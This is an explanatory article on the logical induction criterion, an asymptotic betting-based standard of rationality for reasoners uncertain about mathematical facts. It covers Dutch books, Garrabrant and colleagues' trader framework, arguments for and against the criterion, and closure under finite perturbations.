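# Asymptotic non-exploitability as a standard of bounded rationality

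## What it means to be unexploitable in the limit

Asymptotic non-exploitability is a proposed standard of rationality for reasoners with limited computing power. A reasoner meets it if no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from the reasoner's stated probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The standard is asymptotic because it concerns winnings over an endless run of days, not the quality of the reasoner's beliefs on any one day. The best-known version is the logical induction criterion, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed as a partial answer to the old problem of how to be rationally uncertain about mathematics. The paper presents the criterion as a weakened form of the Dutch book test, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used in the first half of the twentieth century to defend the ordinary laws of probability.

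### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

The record calculation of pi runs to 314 trillion digits and took a single server nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The digit in position 10<sup>100</sup> is far beyond the reach of such a calculation. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that people still sensibly give each of its ten possible values a probability of about one tenth. The definition of pi determines the digit, though, so anyone who knows the definition lacks only the computation. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty.

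Logical uncertainty differs from the uncertainty that probability theory usually handles. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer running a known program whose output nobody has seen. If the output depends on a coin toss that took place out of sight, only observation can settle it. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, an observer can settle it by thinking or calculating for longer, without new evidence about the world.

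Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second case. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B holds in every situation in which A does. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose it is true. Then B is a theorem of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1+1=2". Since "1+1=2" has probability 1, B must have probability 1 as well. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so B must have probability 0, and one tenth is wrong in both cases. Nothing in the argument is special to pi, so every theorem must have probability 1, however hard it is to prove.

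Yuan explains the same result in terms of models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Probabilities that obey the laws amount to a distribution over these models. Every theorem holds in all of them, so such probabilities can express doubt about sentences that the axioms leave undecided, but never about a digit of pi, which the axioms settle.

An obvious repair is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967, and others have since. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the main question, which is what the probability should be before the proof arrives. A reasoner could be nearly certain, for no reason, that the remote digit is a 9 without breaking any rule.

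### Dutch books and logical omniscience

The statistician Leonard Savage described the difficulty in terms of money, in a passage that opens Hacking's paper. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The usual arguments for the theory also rely on bets.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, that together lose the reasoner money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example. Someone assigns probability 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation, and is willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket on each that pays $1 if it is true. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer is certain to lose two cents. The general theorem is that a bookie can build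 such a set against any probabilities that violate the axioms of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, roughly that nobody can build one against probabilities that obey the axioms. The loss is hypothetical, since a person can always decline to bet, but defenders of the argument consider the vulnerability itself to be the flaw.

A bookie can exploit a reasoner who is unsure of a theorem with a single bet. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7 and the reasoner prices that claim at 10 cents, a bookie who has done the calculation can buy a ticket from the reasoner for 10 cents and collect $1. In general, a reasoner who sells a $1 ticket on a necessary truth at price *q* loses 1 − *q*. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, the bookie only needs to know a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires logical omniscience, which means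 knowing all the logical consequences of what one already accepts. More effort would not achieve this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

Most people would not call the shortfall irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to check ((p → q) → p) → p, which is a logical truth. The student is surely not irrational for being less than certain of it before filling in the table, or for growing more confident with each row. Pettigrew traces the trouble to the phrase "however things turn out", which the classical argument applies only to logically possible worlds. A bet can therefore be a sure loss even when the person cannot see that it is. Hacking's remedy was to count every "personally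 possible" world, meaning every world that the person's experience and reasoning have not yet ruled out. A bet that loses in every logically possible world is then not a sure loss if it wins in some world the person has not ruled out.

The logical induction criterion uses a similar idea, except that a mechanical proof process does the ruling out. It weakens the classical test further, because the bookie, like the reasoner, has limited computing power, and a loss counts against the reasoner only if it grows without limit.

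### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

The setting has three parts. The first is a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that publishes more established sentences as the days pass. We write D<sub>n</sub> for the finite set of sentences it has published by day *n*. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

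The second part is the *market*, which is the reasoner's sequence of probability assignments, one per day, read as prices for shares in sentences. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.75, then on day *n* the reasoner must buy φ-shares from anyone, or sell them to anyone, at 75 cents each. Fixing the prices for each day separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

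The third part is the *trader*, a strategy that each day chooses purchases and sales as a continuous function of the prices so far. Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and that a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it spends a net 60 cents, which is also the net value of its new holdings at that day's prices. Every transaction is worth exactly zero in this way at the prices on the day it is made, so a trader can profit only if those prices were wrong.

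Continuity matters because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For example, a sentence χ could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers would profit at any price below 50 cents, where χ is true, and sellers would profit at 50 cents or more, where it is false. Without continuity, a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, leaving no price at which it stayed out of the market.

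The criterion concerns only traders that are *efficiently computable*, meaning a computer can work out the strategy for day *n* in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in *n*. The choice of polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster, and a looser limit would give smarter reasoners that run more slowly.

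To decide whether a trader is ahead, one has to value its shares in unsettled sentences, which is done using *plausible worlds*. A plausible world on day *n* is an assignment of true and false to sentences that is propositionally consistent with everything the deductive process has published so far. Propositional consistency covers only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ (the negation of φ) is true in any such world, but a world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and a 3 remains plausible until the deductive process publishes something that rules it out.

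Now let T<sub>i</sub> be the trader's strategy on day *i*, so that T<sub>i</sub>(P) is what it buys and sells at the market's prices, including the cash that changes hands. If $\mathbb{W}$ is the true world, the trader's net worth after *n* days is

$$V_n(\mathbb{W})=\mathbb{W}(T_1(\mathbb{P}))+\dots+\mathbb{W}(T_n(\mathbb{P})).$$

Each term is what one day's trades are worth in that world. Now collect the numbers $V_n(\mathbb{W})$ for every day *n* and every world that is still plausible on that day. Together they form the set of all plausible values of the trader's holdings, across all days. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but unbounded above. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the possible values of the trader's holdings becoming unboundedly high over time without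 becoming unboundedly low. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

To exploit a market, a trader must have bounded losses and unbounded gains. Suppose that a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence on some day *t*, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, where the trader has lost 50 cents on each. From day *t* on, every plausible world values each share at $1. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$0.50 × *t* and eventually grows by 50 cents a day without limit. If the process never settled the sentence either way, the trader's net worth would rise without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true and fall without limit in the worlds where it is false. This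 would not be exploitation, because the possible losses are unbounded.

A trader can also exploit a market when none of the sentences it holds shares in is ever settled. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

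### A sentence and its negation

The simplest case needs no help from the deductive process. Take any sentence φ and a trader that buys one share of φ and one share of ¬φ every day. In every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth exactly $1 from the moment of purchase. The trader's gain on day *n* is therefore

$$1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) - \mathbb{P}_n(\neg\phi).$$

If both prices are 0.40 every day, a pair costs 80 cents and the trader gains 20 cents a day without risk. After *n* days its net worth is 0.20 × *n* dollars in every plausible world, whether or not φ is true and whether or not anyone ever finds out. This net worth never drops below zero and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market and the market fails the criterion.

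Now suppose the gap shrinks, so that on day *n* the two prices together fall short of $1 by 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. That is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and 12.5 cents on the third. The trader still makes a riskless profit every day, but it does not exploit the market, because its total profit after *n* days is 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, which always stays below $1.

Another trader can exploit this market, however, because the definitions don't cap the number of shares. By buying 2<sup>n</sup> pairs on day *n*, it turns a gap of 2<sup>−n</sup> into a dollar a day. The strategy is efficient, since writing down the number 2<sup>n</sup> takes only about *n* steps. A market with that gap every day therefore fails the standard, even though the one-share trader's total profit stays below $1.

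Two more price patterns show more clearly what the definition is sensitive to. All four rows below are for the trader that buys one pair a day.

| Gap on day *n* | Gain after a million days | Gain in the long run | Does this trader exploit the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $200,000 | no limit | yes |
| 2<sup>−n</sup> | just under $1 | at most $1 | no |
| 1/*n* | about $14 | no limit | yes |
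| 0.20 for a million days, then 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | no |

The third market fails the criterion even though it loses only about $14 to this trader in a million days, while the fourth loses $200,000 over the same period and passes against this trader. For a given trader with limited risk, the criterion depends only on whether the trader's total gain is finite, not on how large a finite total is or how early the losses come.

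Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. Their proof constructs one, using an algorithm they call LIA.

A reasoner that runs on a computer can pass this test, unlike the classical one, and much follows from passing it. A decade later, the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still offers logical induction as an answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. But the criterion is a condition on the whole infinite sequence of beliefs, while a limited reasoner has to act on the beliefs it has on a given day, which raises the question of whether the criterion is the right norm for such a reasoner.

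## The case for the criterion as a minimal, unifying standard

Two arguments favour the criterion as a norm. The minimality argument is that any good reasoner with limited computing power would meet it, because failing is such a plain defect. The unification argument is that the criterion captures something central to good reasoning, because many virtues that philosophers and logicians proposed separately follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues state the unification argument explicitly and imply the minimality argument in their comparison with Dutch books. The minimality argument has earlier origins.

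### The minimality argument

Philosophers were asking for a weaker Dutch book test long before 2016. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) proposed the version that counts only the worlds a person has not yet ruled out. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) approached the question through the history of science. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions when Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy, and this counted strongly in the theory's favour. Under the ordinary rules, it seems that known evidence cannot support a theory in this way, because evidence E confirms a theory T only if P(T | E) > P(T), and the two sides are equal once E has probability 1.

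Eells favoured the reply that scientists had learned a new logical fact, which is that the theory accounts for the anomaly. That reply works only if they were uncertain of this fact before, so it needs weaker axioms of probability, which Eells thought desirable in any case. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Hacking and Eells as hoping that a reasoner who is approximately inexploitable would also reason approximately well. They call this idea the cornerstone of their framework.

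Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. If a reasoner fails the criterion, some efficient strategy can drain it of money without limit while risking only a bounded amount.
2. A good limited reasoner would notice such a strategy at work and adjust its prices until the losses stopped.
3. Therefore a good limited reasoner passes, and passing is necessary for good reasoning.

The first premise is just the definition of failure, so the argument depends on the claim that a good reasoner would notice and adjust.

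One objection to the criterion is that no bookmaker is waiting to trade on anyone's opinion about a digit of pi. Critics raised the same point against the classical argument, asking why people should always act as though a cunning bettor were present. Skyrms replied in *Coherence* that such worries concern the argument's "dramatic device", not its underlying logic. On this view, which goes back to Ramsey, the bets only reveal an inconsistency that would exist without them. Someone who prices $1 bets on φ and on ¬φ at 40 cents each is valuing a guaranteed dollar at 80 cents, even if nobody trades.

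This defence covers only some of the ways to fail. Suppose that one in ten of an endless list of remote digits is a 7, and that a market prices each claim of the form "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents before it is settled. The market's prices can be consistent every day, yet a trader who keeps selling these claims keeps making money because the market never learns. The trader's success reveals a persistent error that a short program could correct, and that still looks like a fault even with no bookmaker around. But if the money is only a way of displaying errors, it is unclear why the criterion should treat only unlimited losses as a failure, since the classical argument treats every inconsistency as one, however small or brief. The best answer is probably that a limited reasoner has to learn and will make mistakes while learning, so any standard it can meet has to allow some finite total loss.

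The physicist Matt Leifer raised the opposite objection in a comment on *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Leifer holds that a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the person *believes* that the loss is certain, because truths people don't know have no bearing on how rational they are. On this view, a mathematician can bet against a theorem without being irrational, and logical omniscience was never a real problem. If Leifer is right, losing to a trader whose method one has not discovered does not show irrationality either. Restricting the test to efficient traders partly answers this, because it then covers only errors that somebody could find with modest resources. Leifer's rule is also very permissive, since, like the repair that waits for proofs, it allows groundless certainty about remote digits.

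A more technical problem is that "limited" reasoners may be too limited to meet the criterion. It covers every polynomial-time trader, with no single polynomial bounding all their running times, and no reasoner that itself runs in polynomial time can withstand all of them. The sentence χ<sub>n</sub>, which is true if and only if its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents, shows why. If the market computes its prices in polynomial time, a trader can run the same computation before placing an order, then buy a share of χ<sub>n</sub> if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. Either way the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it never has more than $1 at risk. The rule that strategies must be continuous does not prevent this, because the trader computes the price itself and its order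 does not depend on the posted one.

A good limited reasoner can be expected to notice and stop its losses to traders only if it has more computing power than they do. Garrabrant and colleagues' framework can accommodate this, since it works just as well with linear-time traders. The argument therefore supports a family of criteria, each a minimum standard for reasoners comfortably stronger than the traders it covers, and gives no special status to polynomial time.

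Every actual reasoner also stops eventually, and by then no trader has won more than a finite sum. A defender has to say that the unlimited loss reveals a fault already present in the reasoner's program, which can never correct an error that a simple strategy can find. This seems right for a market that would price "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. It is less convincing for tiny errors. If the prices of φ and ¬φ always add up to one ten-thousandth of a cent less than a dollar, the market fails the criterion, yet a trader who buys one pair a day needs a million days to win a dollar. A larger order wins faster, but the error in the beliefs is the same size, and it is hard to see why such an error would stop a reasoner from being a good one.

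There are other ways to weaken the classical test. The forum post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* considers a bookie who knows exactly as much logic as the reasoner. Avoiding that bookie's Dutch books requires "relative coherence", which means each day's probabilities must respect the logical constraints known on that day. This is stricter than the criterion in one way, because it applies every day, and laxer in another, because it does not require the reasoner to recognize unproved patterns. A relatively coherent reasoner could be almost certain that each remote digit is a 9. Neither condition is a weaker version of the other, so the criterion is not "minimal" in the sense of being the weakest possible standard.

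### The unification argument

The 2016 paper lists 17 desiderata, or features that good reasoning about logical facts should have. Most are much older than the criterion. For instance, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a form of approximate consistency in 1950, and the logician Haim Gaifman formalized consistency in the limit in 1964.

| No. | A good reasoner should... | How logical induction fares |
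|---|---|---|
| 1 | assign and refine probabilities by a computable method | built in |
| 2 | approach beliefs that are logically consistent | follows |
| 3 | be approximately consistent along the way | follows |
| 4 | match its probabilities to how often similar claims are true | follows |
| 5 | be calibrated, so that about 80% of its "80%" claims are true | follows |
| 6 | avoid certainty without proof | follows |
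| 7 | give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list | follows |
| 8 | predict, given enough time, as well as Ray Solomonoff's ideal but uncomputable predictor | follows |
| 9 | have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | follows |
| 10 | know what it knows | follows |
| 11 | expect its later beliefs to be more accurate | follows |
| 12 | resist Dutch books in practice | built in |
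| 13 | become certain of a true universal claim as its instances accumulate | fails |
| 14 | run efficiently enough to be useful | fails |
| 15 | direct its thinking at the claims that matter for a decision | fails |
| 16 | say sensible things about what would follow from a falsehood | no guarantee |
| 17 | count old evidence in favour of a new theory | in a weak sense |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only computability (1) and approximate inexploitability (12), and proved that formal versions of 2 to 11 follow. Their argument from this result has three steps:

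1. Desiderata 2 to 11 are virtues that people proposed separately, for different reasons.
2. They all follow from one simple condition on a computable reasoner.
3. Therefore the condition captures part of what good reasoning about logical facts involves.

Each proof assumes that a virtue is missing, then describes a trader who would get rich as a result.

*Coherence in the limit (2).* Prices must settle. If the price of φ kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could gain at least 20 cents a share on each swing by buying low and selling high. The settled prices must also obey the laws of probability. Suppose arithmetic proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, but φ and ψ each settle at 30 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 50. A trader can buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 50 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60. Once the deductive process has ruled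 out the worlds in which both are true, the payouts cancel in every plausible world and the trader keeps the 10-cent difference. It can repeat the trade every day. Similar traders force the price of every theorem to 1 and of every refutable sentence to 0.

*Learning pseudorandom frequencies (4).* Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, ... be claims that are easy to write down but hard to settle, such as "this digit of pi is a 7" for ever more remote digits. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless subsequence in which the claims are true more or less often than *p*. Formally, for every sequence of weights w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 that such a method can generate, and whose sum is infinite,

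$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\leq n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\leq n} w_i}=p,$$

where Thm(φ<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>i</sub> is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. The result is that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* approaches *p*. Suppose instead that *p* is 10% and the price keeps dropping below 5 cents. A trader buys whenever that happens, but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Its purchases are themselves a subsequence that an efficient method picked out, so in the long run a tenth of them pay $1. The trader gains at least 5 cents a share on average and exploits the market. For the digits of pi, the conclusion depends on the unproved but plausible assumption that no efficient method predicts them.

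*Self-trust (11).* Very roughly, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big)\gtrsim p,$$

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes over time". If a logical inductor now doubts φ, and one asks how likely φ is on the supposition that the inductor will later be more than 95% sure of it, the answer is at least 95%. The inductor treats its future confidence as a sign of truth. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one because of self-referential sentences. Take the sentence "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". On the supposition that the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and a good reasoner should give it a probability near 0, not 50%.

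### The virtue that cannot join the others

Desideratum 13, which also comes from Gaifman, requires that a reasoner approach certainty in a true universal claim as it checks more and more instances without end. No reasoner can combine this with computability and coherence in the limit, although the requirement seems as reasonable as the others.

The difficulty appears with a sentence φ about the reasoner's own prices: "for every day *m*, there is a later day on which the price of φ is below 10 cents". Suppose φ is false. Then after some day *m* the price of φ is always at least 10 cents. This universal claim is true, and a computer can check each instance by calculating one day's price, so by desideratum 13 the reasoner becomes certain of it. But the claim implies that φ is false, so coherence drives the price of φ to 0, which contradicts the claim. Therefore φ is true, so its price is below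 10 cents on infinitely many days and the limit of its price cannot be more than 10 cents.

The reasoner thus ends up disbelieving a true sentence. Worse, φ is a universal claim, and each of its instances has a simple proof that points to a later day with a low price. Extending desideratum 13 to φ would require certainty in a sentence that the reasoner gives at most 10%. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result of this type in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Garrabrant and colleagues later developed logical induction. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), growing certainty in true universal claims, plus some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true statements of the more complex form "for every *x* there is a suitable *y*".

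Logical inductors do not satisfy desideratum 13. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to assign high probability to the claim that no search through proofs of any particular length will find a contradiction. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles strictly between 0 and 1, because arithmetic cannot prove or refute its own consistency. The criterion permits this because worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent remain plausible forever, so a trader who kept buying shares in its consistency would face unlimited possible losses. The criterion also requires some doubt. If the price of "arithmetic is inconsistent" fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. This would exploit the market even though no proof ever settles the bet, because the trader would never spend more than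 $1 in total while its holdings grew in value without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true.

Of the remaining desiderata, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm fails on efficiency (14) and on choosing what to think about (15). For reasoning from falsehoods (16), they give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Since the proof in 1994, the strict logical answer is that everything follows. A logical inductor may well give the mathematician's more sensible answer before it learns of the proof, but no theorem guarantees this. As for old evidence (17), which was Eells's problem, logical inductors keep finding new patterns in old data, but they do so by running through every polynomial-time method, which does little to explain how a scientist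 comes up with a theory.

### Whether shared consequences show that a condition is right

A condition can imply many virtues simply by being demanding. A computable reasoner can meet the condition "Post exactly the prices that LIA posts", which also implies desiderata 1 to 12, but nobody would propose it as a norm of rationality. The criterion is better because it is simple and has a motivation that does not refer to the list. The unification argument therefore depends partly on the minimality argument, and is weaker for anyone who doubts that exploitability is a defect.

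The virtues that follow are also weaker than the ones people asked for. Most of the theorems concern an endless sequence of sentences and state that the price of the *n*th sentence is nearly right by day *n*, for all *n* beyond some day *N*. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner", but they put no limit on how large *N* may be. They motivate approximate coherence (3) with a reasoner that is 100% sure that a program outputs 0 on input 7, and also 100% sure that it outputs 1, until it can run the program. The theorem rules out making this error forever across an endless series of inputs, but not making it on input 7. Avoidance of certainty (6) is weakened in a similar way. The natural rule would forbid certainty about an unproved sentence on any day, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors break it and instead satisfy a rule about the limits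 of the probabilities.

Desiderata 2 to 11 may share a common core, or they may follow from the criterion only because each was restated as a condition on limits, which a strong enough limiting condition was bound to imply. The truth seems to lie somewhere in between. Asymptotic versions are not automatically easy to satisfy, as the failure to meet desideratum 13 shows, and a reasoner that only waited for proofs would miss several of the others. But the theorems unify the desiderata only as long-run properties. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm achieves desiderata that it meets only asymptotically or with slowly vanishing errors.

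Garrabrant and colleagues compare their case for the criterion with the case for ordinary probability theory, which also draws support from the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books. The classical case is tighter in two respects. First, Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem, so avoiding Dutch books is equivalent to obeying the probability axioms, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the criterion implies its good properties, not the converse. Second, the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the classical argument, such as pr(A∨B) = pr(A) + pr(B) for incompatible A and B, apply to a person's beliefs at a single moment. The classical argument can therefore show what is wrong with a person's beliefs today, but it requires logical omniscience, which is impossible. The criterion doesn't require omniscience,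 but it also can't be used to judge beliefs on any particular day.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely possible

*Logical Induction* presents its approach as a "partial solution" and says the criterion captures only "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" when deductive power is limited. It concedes that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that the algorithm's good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically with poor convergence bounds. It calls the result a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty. The phrase "a portion" is compatible with several different claims, which defenders and critics often fail to distinguish.

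The minimality argument tries to show that the criterion is a necessary condition, meaning that every good limited reasoner satisfies it. The argument holds up best for a reasoner that runs indefinitely and has more computing power than the traders. Without those qualifications, no polynomial-time reasoner would count as good, not even one that somehow posted a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day.

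The criterion is *sufficient* if every reasoner that passes is a good one. Neither argument supports this, and the paper's own list counts against it, since LIA passes but fails on efficiency and on choosing what to think about. The paper also argues informally that a logical inductor must learn every pattern that can be spotted efficiently, because otherwise some trader would use the missed pattern to exploit the market. This argument rules out only patterns that the market *never* learns, so it doesn't show that the criterion is sufficient, though it can seem to.

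The last claim is a theorem that a single computable procedure can have formal versions of virtues 1 to 12 all at once. This was far from obvious in advance, given that adding desideratum 13 makes the combination impossible. The result does not depend on whether being exploitable is irrational, so someone who rejected the betting interpretation could still accept it and regard the traders as a device for proving it.

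Objections to the criterion therefore need to be sorted by which claim they challenge. A bad reasoner that meets the criterion would show only that it isn't sufficient for good reasoning, and a good reasoner that fails it would show only that it isn't necessary. Neither would affect the existence proof, though one could still question how much the asymptotic versions of the virtues are worth to a reasoner with finite time.

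## The objection that any finite run of beliefs is allowed

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one can ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by pricing every sentence at zero, and it will still be a logical inductor. This follows from a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then one is a logical inductor if and only if the other is, however far apart their prices are on the remaining days. The theorem requires only that both are markets in the paper's sense, which means that a computer can calculate all the prices and that each price is a rational number from 0 to 1.

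### Why finitely many days cannot matter

The idea of the proof is that finitely many days can change a trader's wealth by only a finite amount, which cannot turn a bounded gain into an unbounded one. One complication is that traders react to past prices. If a trader keeps comparing each day's price with the price on day 23, changing the day 23 price might alter its behavior forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by translating the trader. Suppose that a trader exploits the original market, and that the altered market agrees with the original from day *N* on. The translated trader follows the same instructions, except that wherever they refer to a price from before day *N*, it uses the price that the original market posted. It therefore places exactly the same orders in the altered market as the first trader placed in the original. From day *N* on it also pays the same prices,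 so the two traders' fortunes can differ only in what they paid earlier. If s<sub>i</sub>(φ) is the number of shares of φ that they buy on day *i* (negative for a sale), and ℙ and ℙ′ are the original and altered markets, the translated trader is ahead by

$$\sum_{i<N}\sum_{\phi} s_i(\phi)\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)-\mathbb{P}'_i(\phi)\big).$$

The difference between the two traders' net worths is a fixed number, because there are finitely many days, each order covers finitely many sentences, and no price can change by more than a dollar. It is also the same in every plausible world, since the two traders hold identical shares. If the first trader's net worth is bounded below and unbounded above, so is the translated trader's. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives the "if and only if".

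On the ruined 23rd day, for instance, a trader could buy 2<sup>23</sup> shares of "1+1=2" at a price of zero and collect about $8.4 million, but it can do this only once. The money doesn't help it exploit the market later, because the criterion already covers traders willing to risk any finite sum.

### A reasoner that starts 10<sup>100</sup> days late

The same theorem covers much worse cases than one bad day, such as a reasoner that gives 99% to falsehoods for 10<sup>100</sup> days and then follows LIA. No program can recognize every falsehood of arithmetic, so to keep the prices computable, the falsehoods must be ones a program can recognize, such as false sums. The reasoner prices "2+2=5" and every other false sum at 99 cents, true sums at 1 cent, and everything else at 50 cents. Meanwhile, it calculates LIA's prices without using them. After day 10<sup>100</sup>, it posts LIA's prices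 forever.

This reasoner is a logical inductor, because its prices differ from LIA's on only finitely many days. A trader who sells it one share of "2+2=5" every day makes 99 cents a day and is nearly 10<sup>100</sup> dollars ahead when it switches to LIA's prices, after about 10<sup>100</sup> days. For comparison, the universe is about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> days old. A trader who doubles the order each day makes far more. Both profits are finite, and no efficient trader can add an unlimited amount to them afterwards by trading at LIA's prices.

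The theorem also implies that a good finite record doesn't show that a reasoner meets the criterion. A reasoner could post the same prices as LIA, a logical inductor, for 10<sup>100</sup> days and still fail the criterion by pricing "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever after.

Every person, institution or machine that anyone will ever observe states beliefs about a finite number of sentences on a finite number of days. Any such record could be continued with LIA's prices, giving a market that meets the criterion, or with a price of 50 cents on "1+1=2" every day from then on, giving a market that fails it. The computability condition doesn't rule out any record, since a computer can reproduce any finite list of prices. An observer with the complete record of a reasoner's beliefs therefore cannot tell whether the reasoner meets the criterion. It seems to follow that the criterion can't be used to criticize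 or endorse any reasoner that anyone has observed.

### Judging methods instead of records

The defence of the minimality argument already suggests the reply that the criterion applies to a reasoner's program, not to its record of beliefs. Someone who can read the program may be able to prove that it passes or fails without waiting, which is how Garrabrant and colleagues know that LIA passes.

This reply defeats the objection as stated. The premises concern what one can learn from a record, while the conclusion concerns reasoners, and there are other ways to learn about a reasoner than by watching it. But the late-starting reasoner is also a method, with a short and definite program, and it passes the criterion when judged as one. A sensible reader of the code would object to its pointless instruction to post nonsense until a certain date, but the criterion gives no grounds for that objection,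 since the reasoner passes with or without the instruction. A failing grade is just as uninformative about any particular period, because the fault may show up only after 10<sup>100</sup> days of excellent prices.

The reply is also harder to apply to reasoners whose program nobody has, such as human forecasters. A human brain that will stop working within a century has no obvious infinite sequence of future beliefs. To apply the criterion, one has to imagine how the forecaster would continue with endless time and memory. There are many ways to imagine this, and the forecaster meets the criterion under only some of them.

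A defender can still say that a forecaster's record is evidence about its method. If a forecaster has seen a proof of a theorem and goes on pricing it at 50 cents for a thousand days, the simplest explanation is that its method ignores proofs, and such a method fails the criterion. A method that starts using proofs on day 1,001 is possible but far-fetched. This seems right, so in practice the criterion could play some part in criticizing an observed reasoner. However, the criticism then rests mostly on an assumption that simple methods are more likely than ones with arbitrary switching dates. The criterion does not supply that assumption, and people who accept it could criticize the forecaster directly for ignoring a proof.

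### Forgiving mistakes

Another reply is that closure under finite perturbations is a merit, since any learner should be able to recover from its mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues present the theorem in much this way. They note that a logical inductor may jump to a conclusion, such as complete certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but they can guarantee that it will not stay certain of it. This is an advantage over an ordinary Bayesian, who revises beliefs by Bayes' theorem and so can never recover from a mistaken probability of 0 or 1.

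The theorem also helps prove other results. A logical inductor's conditional probabilities, given some further axiom ψ, should also form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The conditional price of φ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, which causes trouble when ψ is priced at or near zero. If ψ is consistent with the original theory, its price can be that low on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues set the price to 1 on those days and use closure under finite perturbations to show that the result is still a logical inductor. A criterion that counted early mistakes would require a longer proof and might yield a weaker result.

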